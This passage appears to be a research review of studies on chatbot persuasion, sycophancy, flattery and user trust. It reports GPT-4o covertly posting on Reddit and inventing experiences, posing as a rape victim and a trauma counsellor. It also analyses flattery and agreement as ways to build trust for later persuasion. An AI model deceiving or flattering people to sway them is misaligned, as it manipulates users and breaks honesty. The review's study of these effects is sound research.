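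However, Claude also scored higher on teaching people something and on making strong arguments. Its biggest advantage among the persuasion methods, 15 points, was in getting people to plan how they would give. Because Claude differed in so many ways at once, the experiment can't show that empathy raised the donations. The calculation about claims doesn't settle this either, because it covers only political attitudes. Earlier research found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. An accommodating manner could therefore matter more for donations than for attitudes, but nobody has tested this by varying the manner alone.

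### How models and people argue

Two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, compared the techniques that models and people use. Neither measured whether anyone changed their mind after reading a model's reply, so they are mainly evidence about whether chatbots are more accommodating than people.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They took questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discussed these questions with simulated users, who might vent, argue or tell a personal story. The researchers compared 7,657 model replies with 372 popular human comments on the same questions.

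Almost every model reply contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of human comments. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69 percent of model replies and 23 percent of human comments. Models also cited evidence more often, while people more often used personal testimony and negative emotions such as fear or guilt.

Complimenting was the one technique that models and people used at similar rates. This counts against the simple version of the agreeableness claim, that chatbots persuade better because they flatter more. But an accommodating manner also includes encouragement and building a sense of alliance with the user, and both were about 9 percentage points more common in the models' replies than in the human comments.

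The models' behavior also varied widely by topic. They offered encouragement in 53 percent of their replies about mental health, compared with 20 percent overall, and complimented users more in those replies. They were also much more likely to compliment a user who told a personal story. Qwen3 was the most affirming model, and Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on logic and evidence.

When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77 percent. The models also used more framing, presenting an issue in a way that favours one conclusion, and rarely invited users to reflect. So models told to persuade mostly argue more, which fits the high number of claims in the contest with experts.

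The similar rates of complimenting seem to conflict with the spoken conversations about feminism, where GPT-4o praised the user's insight in nearly all cases. One reason may be that Poungpeth and colleagues counted single replies, while Frantzi and colleagues classified whole conversations, which counted if the chatbot praised the user even once. The models and subjects also differed. The result for compliments alone is also fairly uncertain, because a language model labelled the techniques, and even the two human annotators who checked a sample agreed much less on some techniques than on others.

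The other study, *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), found models that were more accommodating and less informative. It used posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters give a marker called a delta to comments that change their minds, which makes it possible to compare models with people who did persuade someone.

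The researchers had three models write replies to 13,504 posts on social and political subjects. They then searched the text for nine social purposes using classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of language. One purpose was trust, which covers phrases such as "I understand your perspective". Others were sharing knowledge, expressing similarity and conferring status, which includes appreciation and admiration.

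Human comments that earned a delta had 84 percent higher odds of sharing knowledge than comments that didn't, and 58 percent higher odds of expressing similarity. Compared with those successful comments, the models' replies had 47 percent lower odds of sharing knowledge and 39 percent lower odds of expressing similarity. But their odds of offering support were more than six times as high, and their odds of conferring status were more than twice as high. The models also expressed trust in nearly every reply, which the successful human comments seldom did.

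So these models were courteous but weak on the two features associated with success among people. Dönmez and Falenska used GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are older and much less capable than the models in the contest with experts. The models in that contest were also instructed to provide facts. The newer models in the audit of everyday conversations also relied heavily on logic and evidence. These results suggest that models have improved more at argument than at courtesy, though the studies measured different things on different forums.

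Dönmez and Falenska also describe the models' replies as sycophantic, in the narrow sense that they mirror the social purpose of a post, for example by answering a post that shares knowledge with more knowledge. In some cases, GPT-3.5-turbo did this more than successful human commenters. By this definition, a hostile reply to a hostile post would also count as mirroring, although it would not be agreeable.

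In a final test, people read 100 posts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo and a human comment that had earned a delta. In 83 percent of cases, most raters thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. They also agreed with 92 of the model's replies and 66 of the human comments. But the raters were guessing about someone else's opinion, and every human comment had already changed the poster's mind. All of the model's replies expressed trust, so the test can't show whether raters would have liked them less without it.

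A covert experiment on the same forum did measure whether models changed real users' minds. Linch reports that researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post through anonymous accounts, which were more persuasive than about 98 percent of real users. But the model also invented experiences to suit its arguments, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. This gave it the personal testimony that models usually lack, so its success can't be attributed to courtesy.

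## Whether flattery goes with persuasion, trust and repeated use

Two studies from late 2026 compared conversations in which chatbots flattered people with conversations in which they didn't. In one, sycophancy had no detectable link to how far people changed their minds about feminism. In the other, complimenting people was the tactic most closely associated with their changing an answer. Neither study assigned flattery at random, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers measured it and what else differed between the conversations.

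Flattery might also work more slowly, if people come to trust an agreeable chatbot, keep using it, and are easier to persuade later.

### Spoken conversations about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far). Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" chatbot moved 0.96 points towards its side. The "too far" chatbot moved people 0.38 points towards its side.

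The researchers then compared sycophantic conversations with the rest, adjusting for the chatbot's position and the person's starting opinion. People in sycophantic conversations ended up 0.05 points lower on the scale, with a standard error of 0.25. The plausible range is

−0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or about −0.54 to 0.44

which is roughly 5 points either way on a 100-point scale. Each end of that range is further from zero than the whole effect of the "too far" chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that would matter.

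The estimate is this imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and just three of those were with the chatbot that had no position to defend. Some of the 40 may also have been sycophantic. A language model labelled the conversations, and two researchers checked its labels on 19 of them. The model had marked two of the 19 as not sycophantic. One researcher agreed about one of these, and the other agreed about neither. Errors like this make any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

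A bigger problem is that the analysis, as Frantzi and colleagues describe it, measured whether sycophancy moved people up or down the scale, not whether it moved them towards the chatbot's side. If sycophancy added 0.4 points of persuasion whichever side the chatbot took, it would lower scores by 0.4 in one group and raise them by 0.4 in the other. The two groups had about 19 and 18 non-sycophantic conversations, so the effects would almost cancel and the overall estimate would be near zero. The researchers tested whether the effect of sycophancy on people's ratings of the conversation depended on the chatbot's position, but they report no such test for opinion change.

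They did test whether the link depended on people's starting opinions, which is a rough check for confirmation. If sycophancy hardened views, people on either side of the midpoint should have moved further from it. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, but that could easily have been chance.

Sycophancy had a much clearer link to how people felt about the conversation. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the chatbot's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, felt 1.90 points more positive afterwards, and found the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. Part of this link may come from how sycophancy was defined. The labelling instructions listed leaving the user's position "comfortably uncontested" as one sign of sycophancy, and users whose views go unchallenged will naturally feel that the chatbot agrees with them. The label therefore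 doesn't separate actual agreement with the user from an accommodating manner.

A comparison between the two chatbots that took a side is more informative. Both were sycophantic in about 87 percent of conversations, but one moved people two and a half times as far as the other, so the presence of sycophancy can't explain the difference between them. They argued very differently:

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot did this | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
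|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% |
| Addressed the reasons of a user who disagreed | 83% | 24.5% |
| Changed the subject to avoid an argument | 21–27% | 55% |
| Hedged | 56–66% | 89% |

(The ranges in the last two rows also cover the chatbot with no position.)

The chatbot that softened its disagreement more was less persuasive. That may be because GPT-4o leans towards feminism, or because good arguments for the other side are harder to find. Users still rated the two chatbots about equally persuasive, so their ratings again didn't match the changes in opinion.

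The speech software was instructed to "Speak in a cheerful positive tone" in every conversation, so even the 40 non-sycophantic ones probably sounded friendly.

### Compliments during disagreements about puzzles

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on advice. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards (the correct answer) or backwards. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, often the wrong one. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

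This design avoids two weaknesses of the feminism study. Success means that the participant adopted the adviser's answer, so a shift away from the adviser's position can't count as persuasion. The AI advisers also used flattery in about a third of their conversations, so there are plenty of conversations with and without it to compare.

A language model labelled 3,563 conversations for 14 features. One was flattery, which it counted when the adviser complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning, for example with "great logic!" or "you're really sharp". This label is closer to pure praise than the sycophancy label in the feminism study, but human labellers agreed only moderately about which conversations contained flattery.

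Jones and colleagues looked at conversations in which the AI was arguing against the person's original answer, and analysed them in three ways:

| Analysis | Odds of success with flattery, compared with no flattery |
|---|---|
| Flattery anywhere in the conversation | 1.55 times |
| The same, adjusted for the other features | 1.83 times |
| Flattery in the adviser's first message, adjusted for the person's opening message | 2.49 times |

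If 50 percent of people changed their answer without a compliment, odds 2.49 times as high would mean that 71 percent changed it after receiving one. No other feature of the adviser's first message predicted success.

These figures cover only AI advisers. Human advisers complimented their partner in about 21 of their 614 conversations (3.4 percent), too few to show whether flattery works for them too.

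### How success could cause flattery

An adviser may compliment someone because that person is coming round. Suppose 200 people disagree with an adviser, and 100 of them would change their answer whatever its manner. The adviser compliments 40 of the 100 who come round, because agreement invites praise, and 30 of the 100 who don't. The odds of success are then 40 to 30 among the flattered and 60 to 70 among the rest, and

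(40 / 30) / (60 / 70) ≈ 1.56

which is almost exactly the first figure in the table, even though no compliment changed anyone's mind.

The labels make this more likely. One example of flattery that the researchers gave the labelling model was "you're spot on!", which an adviser says to a person who has just agreed. The AI advisers also flattered people more if they had agreed with them from the start.

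Advisers often acknowledged a person's point before correcting it, with phrases such as "I see why you'd think that, but". Unlike flattery, this form of accommodation was associated with less success, and the odds of success were 0.39 times as high when advisers used it. A simple explanation for both associations is that advisers acknowledge objections from people who resist and compliment people who are giving way. It would be odd if compliments persuaded people and acknowledgement put them off that strongly. Adjusting for the other features, including how much the person disagreed, left the link between acknowledgement and failure no longer significant, while the link with flattery remained.

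The analysis of the adviser's first messages best addresses this problem, because the adviser sent them before it could see the effect of its arguments. But participants always wrote first, so the adviser could still respond to signs of doubt. Someone who opens with "I said backwards, but now I'm wondering" has shown they might change their mind, and an adviser could easily reply that this is good thinking. The researchers adjusted for the opening message's length, whether it disagreed or probed, and whether it was a statement or a question, but those controls would miss much of the hesitation in such a message. In the first two experiments, the last question each person discussed was one they had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21 to 23 percent, so many may have been wavering before the adviser said anything.

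Jones and colleagues say that only random assignment could establish whether flattery caused the advisers' success. The flood barrier experiment did randomly assign who heard "Great question", and the warmer assistant was no more persuasive. But that assistant praised people's questions, while the advisers praised people's reasoning, so personal compliments may still make an adviser more persuasive.

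### Flattery and the gap between AI and human advisers

Even if every compliment had persuaded the participant, flattery would explain very little of AI's lead over people in these experiments. In the fourth experiment, participants' final answers matched the AI adviser's 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent of the time. Those figures include questions on which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before anyone knew how reliable the adviser was, the AI persuaded participants 83 percent of the time and people did so 50 percent of the time.

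GPT-5 was much less of a flatterer than GPT-4.5. On the same questions, it used flattery in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for the older model. That is only about 5 percentage points more than the human advisers. If a compliment really raised the chance of success from 50 to 71 percent, the extra flattery would add

0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 percentage point

to a lead of 33. The calculation is rough, because it applies an estimate from mostly GPT-4.5 conversations to GPT-5. But an error in that estimate would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

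Other differences were much larger. GPT-5 used calculations or mathematical reasoning in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for people, and its messages were about four times as long. When arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the subject, so this contest is weaker evidence about skilled persuaders than the one with elite debaters.

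### When people learn whom to trust

The main purpose of these experiments was to find out whether people learn to rely on accurate advisers and ignore inaccurate ones. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In some versions, participants found out the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser then argued against them on a fifth question:

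| How often people adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third experiment, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth experiment, AI with feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
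| Fourth experiment, human with feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

(The third experiment's conversations had lower success rates because the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence.)

People relied more on accurate advisers only when they received feedback. Without it, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In everyday use, people often ask chatbots for advice they can't check, such as whether to confront a colleague, so they may never learn whether it was good.

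Trust also started high and mostly fell when people saw mistakes, instead of growing with each conversation. This suggests that a pleasant manner can build only limited trust over time, at least over five short chats.

Participants found the AI advisers slightly more likeable than the human ones, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But their willingness to follow an adviser in a real situation depended more on accuracy. They rated that willingness at 4.0 for an AI that had been right half the time and 5.4 for one that had always been right, compared with 3.8 and 4.3 for the human advisers. The always-accurate human scored much lower than the always-accurate AI, perhaps because the human often gave poor explanations for right answers.

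### How agreement could earn trust

People who get no feedback may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't detect this effect, because every adviser agreed with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions.

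An invented example shows how judging advisers this way could make later persuasion easier. Suppose a user is right on 80 percent of two-option questions and is aware of this. One chatbot simply repeats the user's answers, so the user believes it is right 80 percent of the time. A second chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the user thinks. It agrees with the user when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

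0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of cases

The user thinks this chatbot has an 80 percent chance of being right when it agrees and a 20 percent chance when it disagrees. Overall, the user believes its accuracy is

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 64 percent

So the user trusts the worse chatbot more.

Now suppose each chatbot argues against something the user is 80 percent sure of, which means odds of 4 to 1. The chatbot that always agreed is more persuasive because of its earlier agreement. The user multiplies the odds by the chatbot's perceived chance of being wrong divided by its perceived chance of being right. For the chatbot that always agreed, this ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, which lowers the user's confidence to 50 percent. For the more accurate chatbot, the ratio is 0.36 / 0.64, which lowers their confidence to 69 percent.

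This would be conversion, which agreement can't produce within a single argument. It depends on the user not realising that the first chatbot was only copying them, and on the chatbot eventually disagreeing, which a very sycophantic one may never do.

### Agreement with and without praise

Sun and Wang tested the first step, from agreement to trust, in their experiment on driverless cars. When the chatbot was neutral and professional, taking the user's side made it seem more authentic than giving a balanced view did, and users trusted it more. When the chatbot was complimentary, taking the user's side had the opposite effect on both authenticity and trust.

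Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought but look for a motive when they get two together. A chatbot that says "driverless cars do have serious safety problems" may seem well informed. If it also calls the user wise and thoughtful for noticing, the user starts to see the agreement as a sales technique.

Taking the user's side reduced psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be telling you what to think. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which raised trust. A chatbot trying to persuade someone has to hold its position, but it could still use praise to gain trust.

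Tone reversed the effect of agreement even though users barely noticed the difference between the complimentary and neutral chatbots. This is surprising, and the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, the slower route works best for chatbots that agree without praising the user. Assistants that combine agreement with lavish praise, as GPT-4o often did, would gain less trust than they might by agreeing alone. They could still gain some, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an endorsing chatbot more than a disapproving one.

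### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment, long enough for a habit to form. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

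People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was weaker among those with the affirming chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. It appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. People also felt more understood by the affirming chatbot, and this feeling grew slightly over time, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

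In a mediation analysis, feeling understood accounted for an estimated 59 percent of the shift towards AI advice, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48 percent. The two overlap, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Increased certainty didn't explain the shift. But participants weren't randomly assigned to feel understood, and people may say that a chatbot understands them because they already like using it.

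The experiment is weaker evidence about return visits. Participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all twelve conversations, which gave them a reason to come back whatever they thought of the chatbot. About 84 percent finished, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots.

In a separate study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which. When choosing which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the affirming chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The study measured preferences after three exchanges with each chatbot, and many people might feel differently after a month.

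People in the three-week experiment also said they were more likely to act on the affirming chatbot's advice. This doesn't show that it changed their minds, because the chatbot had instructions to support the user's own views. For example, it might have advised someone to drop a friend when they were already tempted to. Users of the affirming chatbot were also no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, so the result is only weak evidence even that the chatbot strengthened their existing views.

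The experiment also cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone. All the chatbots had the same instructions about tone, but the researchers removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies in a second step. The affirming chatbot therefore differed from the neutral one in both what it supported and how warmly it did so.

An agreeable chatbot could also gain influence by replacing other sources of advice. In another of the paper's studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an affirming or neutral chatbot. Those with the affirming one were more likely to feel that they had talked the problem through enough, and they expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. If that kept them from asking anyone else, they would hear fewer objections to what the chatbot said. Over three weeks, though, they spent no less time with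 others than the neutral group did, and were only slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### From trust to later persuasion

None of these studies tests every step from agreement to trust, to continued use, to changing someone's mind. Sun and Wang measured trust during one conversation. The three-week experiment measured where people would turn for advice, but reports no later attempt to persuade them. Jones and colleagues measured later persuasion, but they varied how accurate the adviser was, not how much it agreed.

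A full test would randomly assign people to use an agreeing or a neutral chatbot for several weeks and let them stop whenever they liked. Each chatbot would then argue against something the user believed, using the same facts and tone. If people who had used the agreeing chatbot changed their opinions more, that would show that past agreement makes later persuasion more effective. Some people in each group should also hear the argument from an unfamiliar chatbot, to show whether the extra trust is limited to one assistant or extends to AI in general. The researchers would need to include people who had stopped using their chatbot, because those who keep using it are likely to trust it most.

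Existing results suggest that the effect might be small at first. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell about 6 points further among people with high trust in AI than among people with low trust. Suppose the two groups were two standard deviations apart, so that each standard deviation of trust was worth 3 points. If three weeks of affirmation raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, as it did the relative preference for AI advice, later persuasion would increase by

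3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.6 points

This assumes that trust causes the extra persuasion, which those experiments did not establish. Years of use could build more trust than three weeks, or the effect could level off.

Long use can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In the puzzle experiments, the AI kept all five conversations in memory, and it conceded in 0.8 percent of first conversations but 9 percent of fifth ones. When it conceded during a disagreement, people adopted its assigned answer 8 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when it didn't. Some of that gap arose because stubborn people were both harder to persuade and more likely to get a concession. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations, so newer models may be less prone to this.

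The slower route could help explain AI's wins over human persuaders only if participants already trusted AI in general after years of using agreeable assistants. But in their third experiment, Jones and colleagues showed some participants only a message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no argument. On the final question, 17 percent of them adopted that answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. The researchers had called the assistant "experimental", which may have made people more wary of it. Even so, if people changed their answers mainly because they already trusted AI, the gap should have been much smaller.
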